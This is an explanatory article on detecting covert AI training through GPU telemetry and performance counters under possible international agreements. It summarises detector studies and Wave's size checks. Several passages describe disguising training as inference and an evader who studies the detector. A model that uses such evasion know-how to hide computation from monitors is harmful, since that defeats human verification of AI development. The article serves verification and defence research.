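# Performance-counter telemetry and the detection of covert workloads on AI accelerators

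## What the verifier wants to know and what counters record

AI accelerators are chips designed for the repetitive arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American company NVIDIA. Like other processors, they record their own activity, such as how busy they are, how much power they draw and how often they access memory. Engineers use these readings, or telemetry, to speed up programs and find failing machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using them to check whether the chips in a data centre are doing the work their operator says they are doing. Whether this could succeed against an operator determined to hide something is disputed.

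Suppose that under some future agreement, anyone may serve a model, but training a large new one requires permission. A company declares a cluster of several thousand GPUs and says the cluster only serves a finished model to customers. The verifier, an outside party that checks the company's claims, wants to know whether the cluster also trains a model. Serving is the declared workload. Any training would be a covert workload, meaning computation on known chips that the operator has left undeclared or disguised as declared work. The verifier cannot simply read the code, which the company guards as a trade secret, so the question is what it could learn from the chips' own readings.

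### Training and inference

A neural network consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Serving a model means running inference, in which the chip performs a forward pass without changing the weights. The user's text, converted to numbers, goes through the network's layers, each layer multiplies its input by its weights, and the network outputs a prediction.

Training also starts with a forward pass, on data for which the developer has the right answer. The chip compares the prediction with the answer, then runs a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The optimiser then updates every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats with new data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs in which hundreds or thousands of accelerators work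 together for weeks or months and compute thousands or millions of such updates.

Training and inference differ physically, so sensor readings might help tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Training on a given number of tokens (the units in which language models count text) therefore takes about three times the energy of inference on them. This ratio applies to the energy used for equal numbers of tokens, and does not imply a fixed difference in the power a chip draws at any moment. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described other signs of training. They expected the largest training runs of that year to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic patterns of communication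 between machines and little internet traffic.

Training and deployment are less cleanly separated than this suggests. Heim and colleagues place a stage of enhancement between them, in which a developer refines a trained model on a smaller data set. Enhancement is physically training, with all three steps, but it may be too small for any rule to cover. The verifier therefore has to establish what sort of work a cluster is doing, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification, and estimate how much, which they call compute accounting. Compute accounting is useful even without workload classification, because the total computation a customer consumed is an upper limit on any single workload within it.

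### Where the proposal came from

Shavit made the first detailed proposal for verifying rules on AI training by monitoring chip use, and modeled it on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for reactors and for bombs, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on inspectors to check which they are producing. Accelerators pose a similar problem. Shavit proposed that firmware on each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the transcript leads to the weights in the snapshot. Supply-chain tracking would stop anyone from amassing uncounted chips.

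That scheme doesn't use performance counters. A snapshot preserves part of what the chip was computing, whereas a counter records only how much of some activity took place. Counters entered the discussion because they already existed. Heim and colleagues list them among the ways a cloud company could measure how much computation its customers use.

Such measurements would have been relevant to Executive Order 14110, which took effect in October 2023 and required developers in the United States to report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. The government rescinded it in January 2025. In late 2026 the question matters mainly because of diplomacy. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what they call super intelligence, with the next exchange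 due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported alongside faster work on military crisis communications. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out a week later.

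These promises concern talking and command, and chip telemetry could not check the promise about command because no counter records whether an officer approved a strike. Telemetry would be needed for a limit on training itself. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that monitors, restricts or prohibits training above certain thresholds and leaves inference free. Rahman and Tajdari cite this proposal as a motive for their own work. Such an agreement would depend on the distinction between training and inference in the opening example.

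### Counters on a CPU

A performance counter is a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, that goes up by one whenever a particular event occurs, such as a clock tick, a completed instruction, or a wrong guess about which way a program will branch. On an ordinary central processing unit (CPU), software with the operating system's permission selects an event by writing the event's code into a control register, lets the program under study run, and reads the total at the end or at regular intervals. Modern CPUs support hundreds of events but have only a few physical counters, according to *Real time Detection of Spectre and Meltdown Attacks Using Machine Learning* (2020), so an analyst who wants to count many kinds of events usually has to measure several times. Chip makers built the counters for debugging and performance work, and security researchers later used them to look for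 malware and certain attacks.

Counts are not perfectly repeatable. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023), a survey of this security work, describes non-determinism, in which the same program can produce different totals on different runs, and contamination, in which other activity on the machine can be included in the count. Someone tuning a program can tolerate these errors, but they are a bigger problem for a detector that depends on small differences between suspicious and harmless behaviour.

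Many of the events that interest security researchers concern the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds copies of recently used data. The processor can get data from the cache (a hit) within a few clock cycles, but fetching data that isn't there (a miss) from main memory can take hundreds. Programs use the cache differently, so the number of misses is a rough clue to what sort of program is running.

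The difference in speed can also leak information, such as whether a piece of data was already in a cache. This kind of leak is called a timing side channel. Even when two programs on one processor aren't allowed to read each other's memory, the timing of their shared hardware can give one program hints about the other's activity, sometimes enough to reconstruct a secret key. Attacks that exploit this tend to disturb the cache, so defenders built detectors that use CPU counters, but later attacks evaded some of these detectors.

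A covert channel is a hidden path for sending information, in which a sender deliberately influences something that a cooperating receiver can observe, such as the timing of a shared component. The word "covert" is also used in the literature on hidden computation, where the operator conceals the work itself, including the chip-hours and electricity it consumes, and nobody needs to receive a message. A covert channel may carry a few bytes and put little load on the hardware, while the hidden training run that worries treaty designers would occupy thousands of chips for months.

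### Two tiers of readings on a GPU

Management telemetry is the coarse tier, and it is always available through NVIDIA's management library, NVML. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine signals from it once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processing cores and memory, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Collecting them does not measurably slow the workload.

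The name "utilisation" is misleading. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, the reference page for this reading, defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel (a single routine that runs on the GPU) was executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A reading of 100 percent therefore means that the GPU was never idle during that period, but it doesn't measure how much arithmetic the GPU did.

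Profiling counters are closer to what a CPU offers. A developer attaches a tool such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute to a program and obtains, for each kernel, the mix of instructions, the load on each arithmetic pipeline and the traffic to and from memory. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, this is slow because the GPU can collect only a limited number of counts at once. The tool therefore saves the memory that the kernel uses, runs the kernel, restores the memory and runs it again with different counters, until it has everything the developer asked for. Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent for Wave, a 2026 monitoring system that reads counters this way. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page for a permission error, an administrator or a recent driver may also have closed the counters to ordinary users because of a security notice. Detailed counts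 can serve as a side channel on other people's programs.

The two tiers have recently begun to overlap. NVIDIA also offers a data-centre monitoring tool, DCGM, which streams metrics such as the activity of the tensor units (the parts of the chip that multiply matrices) with little overhead. These values are averages over an interval and do not identify the kernel that produced them. NVML has also included metrics from continuously running counters since the Hopper generation of GPUs, as *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes. These metrics cover the mix of instructions, the use of the tensor units and the traffic between GPUs. Samples must be at least a tenth of a second apart, but the totals still include short bursts of work between samples.

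These newer readings are better, with some caveats. Wassermann and colleagues monitored 52 machines, each with four H100 GPUs, for four weeks. Power consumption correlated at 0.79 with the ordinary utilisation figure and at 0.95 with the counter-based utilisation of the GPU's multiprocessors, its main processing blocks. But when they compared raw values with Nsight Compute on a set of test programs, one metric was off by 28 percentage points on average and another by 9, because the values depend on a clock speed that varies. A correction reduced the errors to about 2 points and 1 point, respectively.

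Neither tier records which model a chip is running, on what data, or for what purpose. This makes the method attractive to companies with secrets to protect, but it puts a hard limit on what a verifier can learn. Shavit observes that training a model for the public good and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Heim and colleagues considered it impossible at the time of writing to verify a workload's particular code or data without looking at them, although they thought this might change with confidential computing, in which hardware can run a test on secret material and sign the result. A detector can infer from the pattern of the readings what kind of work probably produced them, but an operator with something to hide has reason to interfere with that inference.

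### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. They are concerned only with large-scale uses of computing, by which they mean roughly what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The verifier has to establish that:

1. declared uses are accurate, so that the company really did the training or inference that it claims;
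2. declared uses comply with the rules, since a company might honestly declare something forbidden (a training set with prohibited biological sequences, say) and hope that nobody notices;
3. known clusters have no large undeclared uses;
4. no hidden clusters exist.

A cheat will choose whichever of these the verifier checks worst, and so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part.

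The serving cluster example falls under the third subgoal, where counters are most useful. If the readings look like training, or show far more activity than the declared serving would need, the verifier has grounds to ask questions. Counters also help somewhat with the first subgoal. They can contradict a declaration, but a reading that fits one is weak evidence that a particular model produced particular outputs. Counters do not help with the second subgoal, which requires testing the model, the data or the code. They do not help with the fourth either, because nobody can collect telemetry from a chip they do not know exists.

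Baker and colleagues do not rely on built-in counters for any of this. On the chip, their scheme uses secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and cryptographic certificates in which the chip attests what code and data led to a result. They would take any physical measurements from separate sensors that both sides have vetted. Counter telemetry is thus an inexpensive candidate for a job they would give to stronger mechanisms, though they say many of those mechanisms do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

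### Tenant and operator

How far the verifier can rely on a reading depends on who is hiding the work. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two adversaries. The first is a tenant who rents GPUs from a cloud company and controls only the software in the rented space, not the host operating system, the hypervisor (which divides a machine among customers) or the hardware. The cloud company acts as the verifier, or as the verifier's agent, and reads the counters on its own machines. The tenant can change what the chips do but not how the company reads their counters. Heim and colleagues add that a customer can hardly falsify billing records such as the number of machines and hours, and that reshaping a workload to evade more detailed measurements would probably reduce its performance.

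An operator owns or runs the hardware and controls all the software on it, including whatever collects and sends the readings. It can therefore disguise the work, or leave the work unchanged and falsify the report. Rahman and Tajdari exclude the second possibility by assuming that some hardware mechanism prevents the operator from switching off the readings, altering them, or sending the verifier invented ones. They state that software alone cannot enforce this. The assumption is a large one, because in the international case the operator may have a government behind it, and both Shavit and Baker and colleagues want methods that hold up against states. Shavit also assumes that a cheater will break the rules only if it can continue to appear compliant.

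### How to score a detector

A detector takes in readings and either raises a flag or does not. Its detection rate is the share of covert activity it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of permitted activity it flags. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 clusters, of which 10 hide a training run, with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The detector will flag nine or ten of the clusters that hide a run and about fifty that don't, so roughly five alarms in six are false. With this kind of problem in mind, Heim and colleagues warned that an error rate of 5 percent may be prohibitive in practice because of the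 consequences of reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggest further investigation wherever the classifier is unsure. Users can also adjust the balance between false alarms and missed violations. The detector that Rahman and Tajdari built from NVML readings produces a probability of training, and its user chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the threshold low and a cloud company, which does not want to accuse its customers, to set it high.

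A detector's score also depends on its training data. The detector learns from labelled recordings, and if the test uses the same kinds of workload, a high score may show only that it recognises kinds it was trained on. A held-out test leaves a whole kind of workload or disguise out of the training data. Rahman and Tajdari train their detector on every family of disguise except one, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. They do the same with GPU models. In their cross-validation, they also keep all the readings from a single run together in either the training set or the test set, because successive half-minutes of one job are nearly identical.

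Earlier research used easier tests. One classifier reached 95 percent accuracy in telling ten model architectures apart, but Heim and colleagues doubt that such results would carry over to a working data centre, because in most of these studies the researchers ran the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware configurations than a cloud company would encounter. Nor had anyone tried to disguise the workloads. A held-out test against disguises is much closer to the verifier's situation, but the testers still had to think of every disguise in it, and an operator with months of training at stake may think of another.

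## The case for built-in chip telemetry

The most optimistic view of chip telemetry is that a verifier needs no finer data than the management readings every recent NVIDIA GPU already produces. On this view, training makes physical demands on a chip that an operator can rearrange but cannot remove, and those demands are visible even in readings taken once a second. The best evidence comes from a study that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 and presented at a workshop on technical AI governance. They built a detector, spent five rounds trying to defeat it, and invited others to try.

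Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose the coarse readings and regard their result as a lower bound. If a detector works with so little information, a verifier who also has finer counters or a power meter should do at least as well.

### Earlier work on undisguised workloads

Researchers already knew that such readings carry information about what a machine is doing. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes a tool for supercomputer administrators who suspect misuse. From the power draw of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it could identify most programs with precision and recall as high as 90 percent, provided that only one program was running on the rack. (Precision is the share of identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of cases found, which for a detector is the detection rate.)

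Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used GPU readings much like those NVML provides. They labelled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 types of neural network, and gave their classifiers one minute of seven readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The best classifier identified the type 93 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job. With the first minute, no method passed 84 percent, possibly because all the jobs load and prepare data in much the same way. The choice of reading also matters. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU clusters, reports that grouping programs by their performance counters gave different groups from grouping them by their patterns of power use.

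*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another 2026 workshop study, tested something closer to what a verifier needs to know. Its detector learned only from power traces of Llama language models training on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, closely resembled those traces. Inference and the training of an image classifier resembled them less, and BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the detector's boundary. A detector of this kind therefore recognises the training of modern language models rather than training in general.

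Nobody tried to hide the work in any of these studies. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) does consider hidden computation, by criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Gangwal and colleagues used hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) to record 28 kinds of event on a CPU. With samples as short as five seconds, they could almost perfectly separate the mining of eleven currencies from eleven ordinary tasks, such as video calls and games. They recognised that a miner could obscure its pattern by giving up some speed, but assumed it would not, because mining more slowly is less profitable. That assumption is reasonable for criminals seeking profit, but a government that wants a forbidden model may accept the loss of speed.

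### From nine readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre part. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the training was disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 covered scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs.

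During each run they sampled the nine management signals once a second. They then cut the recordings into windows, normally 30 seconds long, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. A program calculates 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, thirteen for each signal, including its average, spread and extremes. Another fifteen measure autocorrelation, which is how closely utilisation, power and memory use resemble their own values one to twenty seconds earlier. Repetitive processes, such as the training cycle, show up in these features. Others describe the periodicity of the power draw, how memory use climbs and levels off at the start of a job, and how often the GPU switches between busy and idle.

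Rahman and Tajdari fed the features to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because each learns from a different random part of the data, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the workload is training. The forest reached 98.2 percent accuracy, compared with 89.8 percent for a simpler method that only adds up weighted features. Much of the information must therefore lie in combinations of features.

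The version Rahman and Tajdari intend for deployment has two stages. The first forest uses all the features to classify a workload as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second forest classifies it as training or inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. They excluded these levels so that the forest would not just memorise particular chips and models, and so that an operator could not fool it by imitating the levels typical of inference.

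Distinguishing training from other workloads required patterns over time. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a static test based on arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they measured, 101 (35 percent) fell inside the range typical of training. These included the stage of language-model inference in which the chip reads the user's prompt. A verifier who relied on arithmetic intensity alone would falsely accuse many honest companies.

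### Accuracy, and transfer to other chips

The detector classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly across all nine GPU models. It flagged 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

The 98.2 percent figure comes from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, including disguised ones, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce it as a baseline without disguises. The detector's training data included other examples of the same disguises, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would detect a new one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) wrongly quotes it as the average for disguises held out of training. The correct averages are lower, as the next part explains.

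The detector worked well on unfamiliar chips if it had learned from a variety of others. In tests on GPU models held out of its training data, it reached 100 percent accuracy on eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the B200, the paper gives 99.8 percent in one place and 99.4 percent in another. These tests seem to have used undisguised workloads. When the detector learned from only one data-centre GPU model, its accuracy stayed above 90 percent on other data-centre chips, but when it learned from only one consumer model, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 percent. A regulator could avoid this problem fairly easily by collecting recordings from several kinds of data-centre chip in advance.

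### Five rounds of disguise

In the main part of the study, Rahman and Tajdari played both evader and defender over a series of rounds. In each round they designed new ways to make training look like something else, then retrained the detector with examples of those disguises. In some rounds they also gave the detector new features. By the end they had 20 families of disguise, most with one to four variants.

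The table gives detection rates by round. Each range runs from the disguise that worked best to the one that worked worst.

| Round | Broad kind of disguise | Detector trained only on undisguised work | Detector from the round before | Retrained detector, disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered patterns of GPU activity | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
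| 3 | Training presented as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier kinds | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Evader has studied the detector | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

A detector trained only on honest work is a poor defence. It missed one of the round 2 disguises every time. Once retrained on examples of a given disguise, the detector caught that disguise 100 percent of the time in every round. The held-out rates in the last column matter more to a verifier. They rose from round 1 to round 4, which suggests that the detector was learning something general about training and not just memorising disguises. The rounds may not be directly comparable, though, because the main text describes training on every other disguise, while an appendix describes training only on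 those from the same and earlier rounds. If the appendix is right, the detector had fewer examples to learn from in the early rounds, which may partly explain its low scores there.

The held-out detection rate averaged 95.2 percent over the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2 percent when the two families from round 5 were included. These averages weight every family equally, but an evader would not choose a family at random. Five of the 20 families had rates below 90 percent. The two lowest rates, 59 and 43 percent, are more informative than either average for a verifier who expects a careful opponent.

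The 43 percent comes from round 5, in which the evader could examine the previous round's detector for weak points. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. That seems fair for a cloud company, which can keep its detector secret from customers, but less convincing for two rival governments. Neither government is likely to accept accusations based on a program it has not been allowed to inspect, so an evader who knows the detector could be the normal case. The verifier might still be able to keep part of the scheme secret, such as the exact training data, but it should probably plan on the round 5 numbers.

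The verifier can, however, combine evidence from many windows. A month-long training run produces 86,400 half-minute windows on every GPU. If the detector flags 43 percent of them and only 3 percent of the windows from permitted work, the difference would be obvious within an hour or two, and the verifier would not need to classify any single window correctly. This works only if the detector flags some windows of every disguised run. The 43 percent is an average over three variants, and if one variant looks like inference in every window, longer monitoring will not expose it.

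The results on several GPUs give the optimistic view its strongest support. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, and the detector caught at least 99.6 percent even when the family being tested was left out of its training. They attribute this to the traffic between chips, because GPUs that train a model together must keep exchanging results, and an evader has to disguise that exchange as well as the work on each chip. They write that the classifier learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But none of the nine signals measures NVLink, so the detector can have noticed the traffic only indirectly, through its effects on power, utilisation or the link to the host computer. This leaves some doubt about what the detector learned, but it does not make the result wrong. If the explanation is right,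 the method should work best on the large training runs that worry treaty designers, since those use many GPUs.

### The energy argument

The experiments are based on an argument from physics, which starts from the fact that training takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens. The extra computation comes from the backward pass, in which the chip calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's input. The second calculation lets the chip continue to the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

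Rahman and Tajdari conclude that an evader can only shift its energy use, for example in time, or train less. Training can't use as little energy as inference on the same number of tokens unless it skips the step that changes the weights, in which case the model learns nothing. They expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others. For outside support, they cite a study of Microsoft's cloud that found inference drew less power than training.

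The energy argument depends on comparing training and inference over the same number of tokens. A GPU that serves three million tokens does about as much arithmetic as one that trains the same model on one million, so a verifier who sees only the total energy cannot tell them apart. The verifier also needs a trustworthy count of the tokens the declared service processed. The detector does not provide one, because none of its nine signals counts tokens, and the stage that separates training from inference ignores the average power draw. The energy argument therefore gives a reason to expect that training will leave traces, but the detector finds those traces mostly by their shape and rhythm. The argument also treats energy as a stand-in for arithmetic, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that energy per operation varies enough to make power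 alone a weak limit on hidden work.

The GPU's power readings seem to be accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with one GPU into a metered socket and compared the meter's readings with the GPU's over 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the GPU reported matched 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The meter also captured power drawn outside the GPU, which the GPU's readings miss. Several disguises made the computer's CPU work hard and raised this power to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary machine learning and scientific work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue for layers of monitoring, since a trick that hides training from one instrument may make it easier to detect with another.

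They also argue that if the verifier can trust the readings, the evader has to disguise the work itself, which wastes computing time. They consider this waste unaffordable at the scale of the largest training runs, but they did not measure it and leave it to future study. Gargiulo and Kulp measured it for four disguises, in experiments with a current probe outside the chip. Training speed fell by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, the operator would need more than three times as many chips, or more than three times as long, for the same run. That would ruin most companies' plans. A state that regarded the model as vital to its security could still accept the slowdown, and might do so readily at the lower end of the range.

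### What a 3 percent error rate means in a data centre

Even at a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a single GPU doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false flags a day, and 10,000 such GPUs would cause about 880,000. This assumes 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day. With overlapping windows, as in the study, these numbers would double.

The detector's precision of 97.4 percent doesn't solve the problem either, since training made up 62 percent of the runs in the study. If training took up 1 percent of the windows in a real cluster and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in four would be right. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) discusses this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, and recommends relating false positives to the amount of harmless activity.

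Detection errors almost certainly cluster by workload, whereas the figure of 880,000 assumes that they occur independently in each window and fall evenly on all GPUs. A program that runs for hours produces thousands of nearly identical windows, and if one of them resembles training, most of the others will too. The study's accuracy results are indirect evidence of this. Independent errors should mostly cancel out when the detector sees more data, yet accuracy rose only from 98.15 percent with 5-second windows to between 98.2 and 99.0 percent with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Such a small gain is what one would expect if the remaining false alarms come from particular programs that always look like training, and the missed cases from training that never does.

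What the verifier can do about errors depends on how they are distributed across GPUs. One remedy is to pool windows, for instance by raising an alarm only when the detector has flagged more than half of a GPU's windows in a day. If errors were spread evenly, each honest GPU would have about 88 of its 2,880 windows flagged and would almost never reach that limit. If they were completely clustered, about 306 of the 10,000 GPUs would be flagged all day and the rest not at all. Pooling would not clear those 306, but they might be running only a handful of programs, and the company could explain each program once. That would be manageable for an inspector, unlike reviewing 880,000 separate flags. The actual distribution is probably somewhere between these extremes, and only recordings from a working data centre could show where.

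The verifier could also raise the threshold. If only 0.1 percent of permitted windows caused a flag, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 29,000 flags a day, and pooling could reduce that number further. But the verifier would miss more training, probably disguised training most of all, because its probabilities are likely to be closer to the threshold. A verifier who cares only about very large runs would do better to keep the sensitive threshold and ignore isolated flags, since such a run should cause flags on hundreds or thousands of GPUs together, week after week. Nobody has tested this at the relevant scale.

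### How far the evidence reaches

The largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, while the runs that concern treaty designers would use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari think training will probably remain distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication, but they had no data on the connections between servers, which differ from those inside one server. Their runs were also brief, averaging less than three minutes each over about 65 hours of wall-clock time, while real training lasts weeks or months and includes pauses, failures and restarts.

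The permitted work in the study did not cover the full range of real work. Rahman and Tajdari name several omissions, including data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many users at once, which is what the cluster in the opening example claims to be doing. Without recordings of such inference, neither the 3.06 percent false-positive rate nor the detection rates can be assumed to hold for that cluster. Real use can also be irregular. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, tracked 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs at Indiana University, mostly between 2020 and early 2023. More than half of the jobs never used the GPU, and average utilisation across all of them was 11 percent. Rahman and Tajdari cite this work among earlier classifiers, but it sorts jobs by project and application records and does not infer their type from telemetry. A commercial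 AI data centre will be much busier than a university cluster, but it too will run programs that researchers did not think to include.

Rahman and Tajdari built all the disguises in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, but an operator who writes low-level GPU code would have more control over what the chip does. They also tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020. These make up most of what cloud customers can rent, but Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own accelerators. Readings from those chips may carry the same information, but finding out would require repeating the work on them.

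The detector determines whether a GPU is training a model, which suits an agreement that forbids training and leaves inference unrestricted. If an agreement allows some training, a flag on a cluster that is permitted to train reveals nothing, because the detector cannot distinguish the declared run from another. It would also miss any amount of undeclared inference.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Software cannot guarantee this against an operator, so the guarantee has to come from hardware. In a later Manifund funding proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software, or in any operating system running beside the workload, could let an evader insert false readings and pass training off as inference. His planned next version uses physical sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera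 and magnetic probes.

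## The case for checking declared work with detailed counters

Suppose the company with the serving cluster declares that it runs one particular language model with 70 billion weights. A classifier based on management telemetry cannot test that claim, because serving a model a tenth of that size is also inference. Profiling counters might be able to, because a given model needs a particular series of matrix multiplications, each with a predictable amount of arithmetic and memory traffic. A verifier can work out roughly what the counters should read if the declaration is true, then compare that with the actual readings.

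Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide the main example of this approach in *Wave*, which uses a GPU's event counts to test claims about the size of the language model running on it. They published their code and data on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*.

### From counts to matrix sizes

Matrix multiplications dominate the layers of a language model, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes. To multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns, the GPU calculates M × N results. Each result takes K multiplications and K additions, so the total is 2 × M × K × N operations. The GPU also has to read M × K numbers from the first matrix and K × N from the second, and write M × N numbers.

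Let M be 2, K be 3 and N be 4, and let every number occupy two bytes. The GPU then performs 48 operations, reads 36 bytes and writes 16 bytes. Someone who sees only these three counts can work backwards:

1. Sixteen bytes written means eight results, so M × N = 8.
2. Half of 48 is 24, which is M × K × N, so K = 3.
3. Thirty-six bytes read means 18 numbers, which is K × (M + N), so M + N = 6.
4. The only two numbers with a product of 8 and a sum of 6 are 2 and 4.

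The verifier cannot tell from the counts which of the two is M. But in a language model, M is the number of tokens the model is processing at once, which the verifier may know. The second matrix holds the weights.

One of Wave's tests uses a layer of more realistic size, in which K is 1,024 and N is 4,096, and processes four tokens at once. If the numbers again take two bytes each, the GPU performs about 33.6 million operations and reads about 8.4 million bytes, 99.9 percent of which are weights. When a model generates text for a few users at a time, its memory traffic is therefore almost a direct measurement of how many weights it has.

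Real counts don't follow exactly from the matrix dimensions. GPUs process matrices in blocks of fixed size, and software pads a matrix that is too small with extra rows. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) mentions a custom kernel that pads such matrices to 8 rows instead of 64. With four tokens, padding to 64 rows would multiply the arithmetic by 16, and a counter of executed operations would include the wasted work. The GPU may also read the same data from memory twice, or find it in a cache and not read memory at all. A verifier has to allow for these effects, and each allowance makes the inferred dimensions less exact.

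### Testing a claim about size

Wave starts from a short piece of inference in which the model generates two tokens. The first comes from prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, and the second comes from decoding, in which the model produces text one token at a time. The verification uses the decoding step. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiling tool, records the counts for each kernel, of which there are 24 according to Rahman and Tajdari. The counts include measures of arithmetic and of bytes loaded, and sept-usc compares observed with theoretical bytes for the weight matrices that begin each attention step, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another.

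The counts then constrain the model's dimensions, like the equations in the small example, and those dimensions determine its size. In a plain design with the measurements above, each layer has four 1,024 by 1,024 matrices for attention and two 1,024 by 4,096 matrices for the rest, or about 12.6 million weights. If the same group of kernels appears 24 times, the model has 24 layers and about 300 million weights, not counting the tables that convert text to numbers and back.

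In the last step, Wave tests the claim with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions or establishes that none exist. If a company claims that its model has at least a certain number of weights, the solver searches for a smaller model that would also fit the counts. The claim stands if there is none. To test a claimed maximum, the solver searches for a larger model instead.

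Both kinds of claim are useful. Xu and colleagues connect the minimum with cloud inference, where a customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider has not substituted a cheaper one. A maximum would matter more to a regulator whose rules apply only above a certain size.

The repository has two tests for each kind of claim, one with a claimed size of 0.75 times the true figure and one with 1.25 times. The solver should find a counterexample to a false claim and none to a true one. In the false claims, the model is either 20 percent smaller than the claimed minimum or a third larger than the claimed maximum. These errors are fairly large, so passing the tests would not show that the method can catch a discrepancy of 5 percent.

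The tests of a minimum cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on two consumer GPUs, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, and one data-centre GPU, the H100. The tests of a maximum also include an adversary who tries to make a model look smaller than it is. They cover one honest case and thirteen disguised ones, all with the layer dimensions used above. This range is narrow compared with the twenty families of disguise that Rahman and Tajdari tried against their classifier.

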